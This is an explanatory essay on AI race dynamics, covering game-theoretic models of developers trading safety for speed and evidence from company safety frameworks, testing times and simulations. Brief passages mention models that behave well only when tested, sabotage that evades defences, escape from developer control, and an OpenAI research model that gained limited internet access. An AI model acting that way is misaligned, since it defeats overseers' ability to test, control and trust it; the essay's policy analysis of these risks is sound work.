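A developer can act on its fear of a rival whether or not the rival is really racing. The simplest response is to hurry, which may mean testing less. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to show how a developer could rationally accept a higher chance of disaster to finish first, even though the disaster would hurt it too. Several later models build on this one or challenge it.

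### A race with one choice

In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI, which will be extremely powerful. Each team has a fixed capability, c, which measures how good it is at building AI. It chooses only its safety level, s, which runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

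The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so a team that wins with s = 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the winner gets to switch on an AI.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it is safe, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster. "Safe" means only that the AI does what its builders want, so an AI that obeys a dictator would count. Musk's emails about DeepMind would probably put him near the top of this scale. The model leaves out enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe success.

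### Two teams that know each other's strength

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and let D be the leader's advantage. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the follower can win only by making up for D with less caution, which means choosing a safety level slightly below s − D.

The follower compares two outcomes. If it overtakes, it succeeds safely with a probability of almost s − D, and it values that success at 1. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds safely with probability s, and the follower values that at 1 − e. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

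s − D ≤ (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses s = D/e, or complete safety if D is at least as large as e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. The follower settles at s − D, just close enough to win if the leader becomes any more careful.

With a lead of 0.2, the formula gives these results:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Chance of disaster |
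|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | none |

The teams, the lead and the technology are the same in every row. Only the level of fear changes, and raising it increases the chance of disaster from zero to 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the derivation above uses only the follower's. Suppose the leader has an enmity of 0 and the follower an enmity of 1. The leader still ends up at 0.2, because if it were any more careful, the follower would overtake it by taking no precautions. So a developer that fears no one can be as reckless as a terrified one if a terrified competitor is close behind, and a leader's carelessness doesn't prove that it was afraid.

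Enmity can reflect commercial stakes as well as fear of domination. A company that would go bankrupt if it came second, and cared about nothing else, would also have an enmity (e) of 1. The model therefore doesn't distinguish carelessness driven by fear from carelessness driven by greed.

### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also examine how much the teams' information matters. They draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, µ. If µ is large, the gaps in capability are usually too big for carelessness to close. In each of three cases, they then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

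- **Nobody knows any team's capability, including their own.** With n teams, each chooses s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Cutting safety by a tiny amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win. Against this, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and its AI is now slightly more dangerous. The formula is the point at which the gain and the loss are equal.
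- **Each team knows only its own capability, x.** It chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1. Weak teams gamble and strong teams can afford to be careful.
- **Everyone knows everyone's capability.** The winner's safety depends on its lead over the second-best team, as in the example above.

For two teams, the paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
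|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2, e = 1 | none | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | none | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. The paper calls this an information hazard, meaning that the teams would be better off not knowing. Which of the other two conditions is safer depends on enmity. In the bottom row, where the teams dislike each other less, it is safer for them to know about each other than to know only about themselves.

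When teams' capabilities are private, the winner takes large risks only if it is weak, which means that all the teams must be weak. When capabilities are public, the winner takes large risks if the runner-up is close behind, however strong they both are.

Adding teams usually increases the risk. With n teams, the average capability gap between the top two is µ/(n + 1), so it falls from a third of µ with two teams to a sixth with five. Extra teams can reduce the risk if capabilities are private and µ is high, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team. In this model, a laboratory founded as a counterweight to a feared rival would therefore usually increase the danger, unless it also reduced the enmity between teams. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

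### Adding luck

The team with the higher score always wins in this model, so a tiny reduction in safety can decide the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, think this is unrealistic for a new technology, where researchers may search for years without knowing what will work. In their version two states compete, and the one with the higher score is only more likely to win. If the scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

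exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

The number m is the race's "decisiveness". A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins about 55% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 5 and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the role of luck disappears and the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues, including the D/e formula.

Risk generally increases with decisiveness. If the outcome depends mostly on luck, a state gains very little by giving up safety, so it would rather be careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say how much an extra million dollars would improve a country's chances. By 1942 the Americans could forecast the date of a bomb fairly well, and they spent heavily on finishing it. They later went ahead with the first test although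 some of their physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

This fits the model, but the war also became more desperate in those years, so decisiveness may not have been the main reason. If the model is right, believing that AGI is near and that more computing power will reliably produce it could be dangerous in itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid and certain progress may increase risk unnecessarily.

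In another version of the model, the loser can also cause a disaster by testing dangerous systems. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so both become less careful. This seems closer to AI, where several companies train powerful models at about the same time. Enmity reduces safety in every version. The risk can get close to its maximum even when enmity is fairly low, if the race is highly decisive or the loser's tests are nearly as dangerous as the winner's.

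One side's carelessness can also make the other side less careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do, and find that a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing against an autocracy than when racing against another democracy, even though it dislikes disasters just as much in both cases.

A longer lead isn't always safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states use a new technology before they have learned to control its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. But when hostility is high, a larger gap increases the risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the same work. In the D/e formula, by contrast, a longer lead always makes the leader more careful.

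### Tan's "suicide region"

In the models so far, the prospect of disaster holds the teams back at least a little. Tan (2026, first posted December 2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may not hold them back at all. In Tan's model, two identical players must decide when to launch an AGI. The winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe hurts both equally, whoever causes it.

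Let V be the value of a successful AGI, p the probability that it is safe, I the cost of launching it, and C the cost of a catastrophe to each player. If the loser gets nothing from a success, the payoffs are:

- for the player who launches: pV − (1 − p)C − I
- for the player who waits while the other launches: −(1 − p)C

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − p)C, is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect a player's choice. Each player prefers to launch whenever V is greater than I/p, but launching has a positive expected payoff only if V is greater than (I + (1 − p)C)/p. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, where each player launches despite expecting a net loss.

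Suppose that p is 0.5, I is 1, V is 50 and C is 100. Launching has an expected value of 25 − 50 − 1 = −26, and waiting while the rival launches has an expected value of −50, so launching is the better choice despite the expected loss. If the catastrophe becomes ten times worse, the two values become −476 and −500, and launching is still better by 24. In both cases the players launch whenever V is above 2, but the V at which launching breaks even rises from 102 to 1,002. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range of V in which they launch at an expected loss.

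Tan concludes that even a limited AI disaster would not slow the race unless it led to new rules that changed the payoffs. Holding only the player who launches liable for damage would change the payoffs, as would sharing the prize. If the loser were guaranteed half the winnings, neither player would have a reason to go first.

The result depends heavily on the assumption behind the figure of −50, which is that the rival launches at the same moment with an equally dangerous system. If neither player launched, both would get 0, which is much better than −26. If the rival waited another year, p would be higher, since Tan also assumes that safety improves with time spent on research. The loss from catastrophe cancels out only because waiting does nothing to prevent it. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a follower has to take extra risks to overtake, so the possibility of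 disaster still affects its choice.

Tan acknowledges that the model describes a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is "the default". A developer in the suicide region must therefore believe that nobody can stop its rival. Without that belief, fear of the rival has little effect in the model. Altman expressed much the same belief to Musk in 2015.

Tan also considers developers who fear a careless rival more than a domineering one. Suppose a company thinks its own AGI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 40% chance. If C, the loss from a catastrophe, is 100, launching first seems to reduce the world's expected loss by 10, which Tan calls a "saviour premium". Since a launch costs 1, the company would launch even if its AGI were worth nothing. The premium grows with C, so the developers who worry most about catastrophe have the strongest reason to hurry.

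Anthropic's founding story fits this pattern, and Tan names Amodei, Altman and Musk as people who reason this way. But every developer can believe it is more careful than its rivals, and at most one of any two competitors can be right.

### Danger as a deterrent

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Tan's. In their model, two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady pace. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms face a risk of disaster that grows with the gap. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits.

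Both firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and the leader stops to let safety research catch up. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Faster safety research and more patience both make restraint easier.

Fudenberg and Koh disagree with Tan because they assume the leader has some control over the danger. When the leader pauses, the gap between AI and safety research shrinks, which lowers the chance of a disaster. The follower keeps racing until it catches up, but then it has reasons to stop too. Fudenberg and Koh are probably right about a developer with a clear lead, because its pause would delay the most dangerous systems. Tan's assumption fits two developers who are level and each sure that the other is about to launch.

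In this model, a rival's progress harms a firm only by reducing its profits. At low levels of danger, that is enough to make firms race, even though they have no fear of being dominated.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The paper assumes that racing has an 85% chance of being safe. It values a safe victory at 1 and a safe defeat at 1 − W, so W, the winner's advantage, corresponds to enmity. If two equally capable countries both hold back, each has an even chance of winning and an expected value of 1 − W/2. If one of them raced and this guaranteed victory, its expected value would be 0.85, counting a disaster as 0. Even then, racing would be the better choice only if W were greater than 0.3. A country would therefore race if it thought that coming second meant subjugation, but not if it thought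 that coming second was a modest setback.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, but its model can't show that rivalry makes countries disregard safety. The model already assumes that they want capability and disregard safety. Each country's security score is its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient". Work on alignment (making AI do what people intend) slows capability down, so both countries reduce it to the minimum. They would do so even if the rivalry coefficient were zero, because doing less alignment work doesn't change the rival's capability and an accident wouldn't lower a country's score.

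*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure how much of a race comes from competition. It models three laboratories that each decide what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. They go too fast because each wants to win a commercial prize and bears only part of the extra danger it creates for everyone. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while under a common rule they would take 69 months with a chance of about 4%.

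The contest for the prize explains 65% of the difference in risk, averaged over the two orders in which these causes can be removed. That share falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of real risk. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would choose to race at that speed. The contest was therefore bound to look important, because in the model it accounts for whatever the other motives can't explain.

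### Is it safer to know where a rival stands?

Armstrong and colleagues argue that knowing a rival's capabilities is usually dangerous, because two teams that discover they are close will each cut safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find this only in very decisive races, where luck matters little. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until m, the decisiveness of the race, reaches about 6. When luck matters more, a state that knows its rival is close still has little to gain from cutting safety, and a state that knows it is far behind can give up.

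The paper applies this theory to four historical cases. The missile gap is its example of secrecy making a race more dangerous. In the space race, the launch of Sputnik showed that the two sides were close, and the United States launched its own satellite only four months later, after one failure. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries know they are far behind the nuclear powers and don't try to catch up. These cases illustrate the theory well, but four hand-picked examples can't test it. South Africa's neighbours, for instance, might not have been able to race even if they had known about the weapons.

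Tan expects verification to help at first and then make things worse. If reliable monitoring shows that a rival is years from AGI, the leader can stop worrying and work on safety. But once it shows that the rival is about to launch, the other side may rush out an unsafe system in self-defence. Tan argues this in words and doesn't derive it from the equations, but it is consistent with the work of Emery-Xu and colleagues, who expect races to become more decisive towards the end, when public knowledge is most dangerous.

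Fudenberg and Koh favour transparency for a different reason. If a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a model, it can build up a lead before its rival can respond, which makes it more tempting to break an understanding to go slowly. The longer it takes the rival to learn of the progress, the harder it is to keep both firms at a safe pace.

Much of this disagreement comes from how many decisions the models allow. Armstrong and colleagues, like Emery-Xu and colleagues, have each side choose its safety level once, so it can use news about a rival only to decide how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh let firms change course at any time, so each can hold back for as long as it sees the other holding back. Real developers release many AI models and can respond to one another, which makes the case for transparency stronger in the early stages. The case may be weaker just before a launch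 that everyone expects to be final, because developers will have no later chance to respond.

How much risk developers take also depends on what they reveal. In Gan's model, laboratories slow down to the pace of the common rule if they all publish their discoveries immediately, because none of them can then get ahead. If a laboratory published only how strong its model was, and not how to build it, rivals would learn that they were behind but get no help catching up.

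### What people do in simulated races

In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise, players act out an AI race with dice, a map of future technologies and a facilitator who decides what happens. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, though five games at conferences had 20 to 60. Players formed four teams, usually representing the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. On each turn, which covered about two years, a team took up to two policy actions and divided its research effort between projects, some of them secret.

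In almost every game, when a team was ready to deploy "radically transformative AI" (the game's term for roughly AGI), the facilitator explicitly offered the team a chance to delay because of safety concerns. No team ever took it, though many of the players worked on AI risk or were training to do so. Companies told governments that safety was important but often neglected it themselves. Near the end, they either ignored it or tried to get others to pay for it.

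In quite a few games, the team in second place attacked the leader, often by hacking, to stop it from deploying its AI. Agreements to slow down were rare, and when teams made one, at least one usually broke it in secret. A few games ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

The formal models above mostly leave out this kind of risk, since their teams can be careless but can't attack each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that the danger is real even if no AI could disarm a nuclear power. A state that wrongly feared such a strike might still be quick to attack in a crisis.

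Several teams often reached transformative AI on the same final turn, and each had to roll dice to find out whether its system was safe. This is closer to the version by Emery-Xu and colleagues, in which the loser can also cause a disaster, than to *Racing to the Precipice*, which has a single winner. The games that went well usually involved early cooperation between governments, or a pause in development before AGI was within reach. Players seem to have found it much easier to stop early than when they were about to win.

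The game's rules may have produced some of these results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted, and they describe it as implicitly zero-sum. Players also knew the game would be over in a few hours, so a team that delayed on the last turn gave up its chance of winning without protecting any real people.

The evidence is also rather informal. The three facilitators helped to design the game, ran it, interpreted the players' moves and wrote the study with one other researcher. They had filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games, and they report most patterns in words such as "often" or "in quite a few games". Many players came from the same small, mostly European and American circles, so their portrayal of the Chinese government as at least as careful about safety as the American one shows what Western players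 expect of China. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume instead that autocracies are less careful, also without evidence from AI.

The study leaves out games from 2023 onwards that used a new "policy tree", which gave players a set of ideas for governing AI. So it can't show whether governments would have done better with policies ready to use.

### From imaginary teams to real companies

All of the formal models assume that safety work slows down the developer that does it. That is sometimes false, such as when a company is waiting for chips anyway. Customers may also pay more for a product they can trust. In such cases, a developer could fear its rival greatly and still gain nothing by cutting its safety work.

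Companies also don't have a single level of enmity. OpenAI's founders disagreed about how dangerous Hassabis was and how much it mattered who won. How safe a model is depends on researchers, managers, lawyers and investors, some of whom may never think about the rival. Nobody has measured enmity for any of these people, so the 80% in the worked example illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast.

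In *Information in risky technology races*, a plain-language summary of their paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that leading laboratories published many of their results and still invested significantly in safety research. They think this contradicts the predictions of Armstrong and colleagues, and that uncertainty about how to build advanced AI explains it. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a laboratory can spend a lot on safety and still spend much less than it would without competitors, and because developers have become more secretive since. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn against relying too much on any one model, including their own.

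The models make some checkable predictions. If the D/e formula is roughly right, a leading developer should cut its testing when a competitor gets close and restore it when the competitor falls back. Followers should be less careful than leaders, and a developer with a long lead should be the most careful. If such a developer cut its testing anyway, fear of being overtaken would be a poor explanation.

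## Has fear of falling behind reduced safety work at AI companies?

Some leading AI companies have safety frameworks that let them take fewer precautions if their competitors do. These frameworks are published policies that list the dangerous abilities a company tests for and the safeguards it will add if a model has them. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

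### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms as large as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI rates a model's capability as "High" if, for example, the model could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

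The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

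Even a charity with no customers and no desire to win could accept this reasoning. If the imaginary company Birch releases a model that will help anyone make a dangerous virus, an attacker refused by Alder's model can use Birch's instead. Alder's refusals then prevent little harm and still get in the way of honest biologists. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also gives a competitive reason, warning that fixed standards "could handicap development if other actors proceed with less stringent safeguards".

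GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* explains how rules like this could increase the total risk. A company can't easily tell how capable a competitor's model is or how well its safeguards work, so it may wrongly conclude that lowering its own safeguards would do no harm. The argument also fails for accidents, which tend to increase with the number of users. If Birch's chatbot already gives people bad medical advice, Alder's chatbot still puts Alder's users at risk by doing the same.

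OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival means little if the rival has almost no safeguards. On an imaginary scale of safeguards from 0 to 10, OpenAI could drop from 8 to 2 and still keep its promise if its rival were at 1, provided it judged that the overall risk would barely change. Critics, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, objected to the clause as soon as OpenAI published it, according to Fortune (2025).

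Under a less-noticed passage in the framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose whenever it decides whether a dangerous model has enough safeguards. The three conditions do not apply to this judgement. A careless competitor could therefore make an ordinary release look more acceptable without OpenAI having to announce that it had lowered its requirements.

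### Similar rules at Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind wrote in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It recommended strong protection against theft for models that could fully automate AI research, but stressed that the whole field would have to provide it.

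The introduction to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) no longer contains that warning, but rivals still affect DeepMind's decisions. When assessing how people might misuse a model, DeepMind considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. It may also accept weaker security than it recommends, if that security at least matches what others use for similar models. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, requires OpenAI to do better than the careless rival.

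DeepMind does not list rivals' safeguards among its considerations when it judges how to deploy a model that can speed up AI research. That seems right because, although a competitor's chatbot can make DeepMind's refusals pointless by answering the same requests, it can't make DeepMind's own model less likely to escape its developers' control.

Meta's 2025 framework used a related test, placing a model in the highest risk category only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic plan. A model that gave attackers no more help than a rival's model already did would presumably not be put in that category.

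Dataconomy's *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (2025) reports that xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for finishing a safety policy, and that the research group SaferAI rated the company's risk management "very weak". By June 2026, xAI had a framework that borrowed terms from the European Union's code of practice for AI developers (xAI, 2026). The company may have produced it more because of regulation than because of Musk's long-standing fears about AI.

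### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy went further than these because it committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't build them in time. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever happens from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

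Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Futurism reports.

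Anthropic admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because it expected to fall behind. This is the clearest case of fear of rivals weakening a safety commitment, though Anthropic described a fear of careless developers more than domineering ones.

The company gave other reasons in its announcement, Anthropic (2026). Its models had become good enough at biology to pass most of its quick tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and a proper laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available before it ended. It also said that the federal government had little interest in safety rules, and that RAND had concluded that its highest standard of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible".

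A promise to pause until Anthropic met an impossible standard would have been a promise to stop indefinitely. This would have been a problem even without competitors, but the company would have had more time to solve it. Because the safeguards were so difficult, a pause would have been long, and rivals could have pulled ahead in the meantime.

Williams and Freund point out that the old promise was weaker than many people thought. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version onwards, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also think the old policy gave the company a reason to deny that a model had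 crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger enormous costs.

Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards but dropped its commitment to stronger ones for future models, including security good enough to prevent theft by a hostile state. That level of security is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also dropped its promise that, once a model could do the work of a junior AI researcher, it would explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

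Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute doubts that the company had much of a safety record to abandon. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she calls Anthropic's earlier stance a "veneer of safety" that served as marketing, and says it neglected present harms such as ordinary chatbot errors.

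Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay models, but only under conditions that depend on its competitors. If there is clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a highly capable model, Anthropic will hold back its own until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that all its competitors can make such an argument, Anthropic will hold back until its precautions match theirs.

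Neither promise applies to a close race in which some developers are careful and others aren't. That is the most likely situation, because a single close competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the first promise, and a single careless one from the second. In such a race, Anthropic promises only to make a "significant effort" to copy a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost, and would not necessarily delay. This resembles the formal prediction that leaders are careful only when they have a long lead.

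### Days instead of months for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models for dangerous abilities, compared with six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the matter blamed competitive pressure. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

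OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Its Preparedness Framework, revised a few days later, says that better models now arrive more often, so the company needs tests suited to "a faster cadence of model deployment". Human experts would still carry out occasional deeper examinations. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) describes the greater use of automated tests as a way to speed up product development.

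Automation probably explains part of the reduction, because a computer can run overnight a set of questions that used to take a team a week. It helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to write a question about.

Frequent releases are a weaker reason for short testing than they seem, because a company can test several models at once. If it finished a new model every two months and tested each for six, it would have three in testing at any time and would need more testers, but it could still release one every two months. The main drawback is that each model would reach the public six months after it was finished, so the company would always be selling an older model than its newest. This matters most when competitors are only a few months behind.

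Competition is the best explanation for the shorter tests, though automation made the cut easier to justify. But the fear of losing customers to Google or xAI would have been enough for OpenAI to make this choice, even without a fear of domination by them.

A longer gap between tests can have causes other than haste. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the maximum interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six. It said the old schedule had forced its teams to test often instead of improving their methods. That explanation is plausible, and nothing in the change suggests that competition prompted it.

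### Late reports on Google's models

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, a document that describes how a developer tested a model and what the model's limits are. Google told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. It published one a few weeks later. Dataconomy mentions wider criticism of Google and OpenAI for rushing tests and publishing safety reports slowly.

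If Google had finished its tests, publishing the report late didn't make the model itself more dangerous. But it meant people were using the model before outsiders could check Google's judgement. Cost is a poor explanation for the delay, since a report costs almost nothing compared with training a model. Google seems to have been unwilling to hold up a competitive launch for paperwork. But ordinary disorganisation could also have caused the delay, so the late report is weak evidence that anyone feared a rival.

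### The promise of a fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had already secured, for use over the next four years. Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike, led the team. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

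Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, based on interviews with people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI had also never explained how to calculate the 20%. Altman publicly agreed with Leike that the company had "a lot more to do" and said it was committed to doing it.

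The promise should have become easier to keep as OpenAI grew. If its total computing power increased fivefold after July 2023, for example, a fifth of the original amount would be only 4% of the new total. But chips were scarce, and OpenAI couldn't use the team's chips to serve ChatGPT's customers or train its next model.

Cost therefore explains the refusals most directly, and competition raised that cost by making each chip more valuable for products. Internal politics may have mattered too. Sutskever had joined the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023, which is unlikely to have helped his team in arguments over resources.

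### Competing to look safer

Competition can also encourage safety work. Amodei has long described Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives an example. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

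Anthropic's best evidence is the spread of safety frameworks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted their own within months of Anthropic's, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require them. But governments were also pressing for such policies. DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024, the same month that governments meeting in Seoul got many AI companies to promise to write one. Anthropic's framework probably served as the model, but its example alone may not have persuaded the others.

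Companies that copied Anthropic's promises may also follow it in withdrawing them. Williams and Freund worry that others will use the February change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting the measures Anthropic added at the same time. These included regular public reports on the overall risk from Anthropic's models and a published list of safety goals.

*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) questions Amodei's account of recruitment. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which gives other companies a false idea of its importance. He accepts that the effects are usually good. His main objection is that Anthropic also encourages its competitors to race to superintelligence, and that even the "top" is far from safe enough.

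The grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) suggest that competition does not simply reduce safety. Anthropic and OpenAI are among each other's closest competitors, yet Anthropic received the highest overall grade and OpenAI came first for risk assessment. The failing grades went to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, a French developer that came last. This pattern is consistent with the formal prediction that followers take fewer precautions than leaders. But the leaders also have more money and staff for safety work, and part of the grade depends on how much a company publishes.

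xAI's record is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of a bad winner makes companies cautious. Musk has feared other people's AGI for more than a decade, but his company fell from fourth place to seventh in the safety ranking.

### More people and stricter reviews in late 2026

By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had reassigned dozens of technical employees from making its models more capable to making them safer and more secure, and it was moving more than 100 others. They included several of its most senior capabilities leads, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). The company also held back general releases of its newest models until it had better classifiers, the programs that detect attempts at misuse.

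Skilled researchers are hard to replace, so transferring them is better evidence of commitment than writing another policy. But Amodei announced the transfer less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, when the company had new reasons to look responsible. The transfer may also slow Anthropic less than it once would have. The company had said a few weeks earlier that it had met its own threshold for AI greatly accelerating its research, so its models could perhaps take over some of the researchers' former work.

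OpenAI described new procedures that same month in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now prepares safety cases, structured arguments backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It also requires a review before a model passes from researchers to other staff, and another before release. These changes followed an incident in which one of its research models gained limited internet access, which led OpenAI to pause some of its work. The company was still competing with Anthropic and Google, so rivalry evidently didn't prevent it from adding checks after the incident.

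In both cases the company mostly judges for itself whether it has done enough. It could review one release strictly and rush the next review if a competitor is about to launch, and the staff who moved to safety could move back.

### Does safety research need a place at the frontier?

Anthropic argues that a developer that falls behind can no longer do the most useful safety research. One good reason to believe this is that some of the worst dangers come from abilities that weaker models lack. Researchers studying how a model might behave well only during tests, for instance, need a model that can tell when it is being tested. A defence against sabotage might also look excellent until a model became clever enough to get round it.

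But researchers can work on a powerful model without owning the company that builds it. Anthropic itself has begun to give outsiders, called embedded evaluators, access similar to an employee's. If access like this became normal, researchers could study dangerous models without building competitors to them. For now, though, they need the developer's permission, and a company with its own model can also change how it trains that model.

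The argument supports being near the frontier much better than it supports being first. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In three months, a company three months behind would have models about as powerful as today's best, and could study the same dangers then. That delay might be serious during an intelligence explosion, but in most other circumstances it seems a small drawback compared with pushing the field forward. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, and that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

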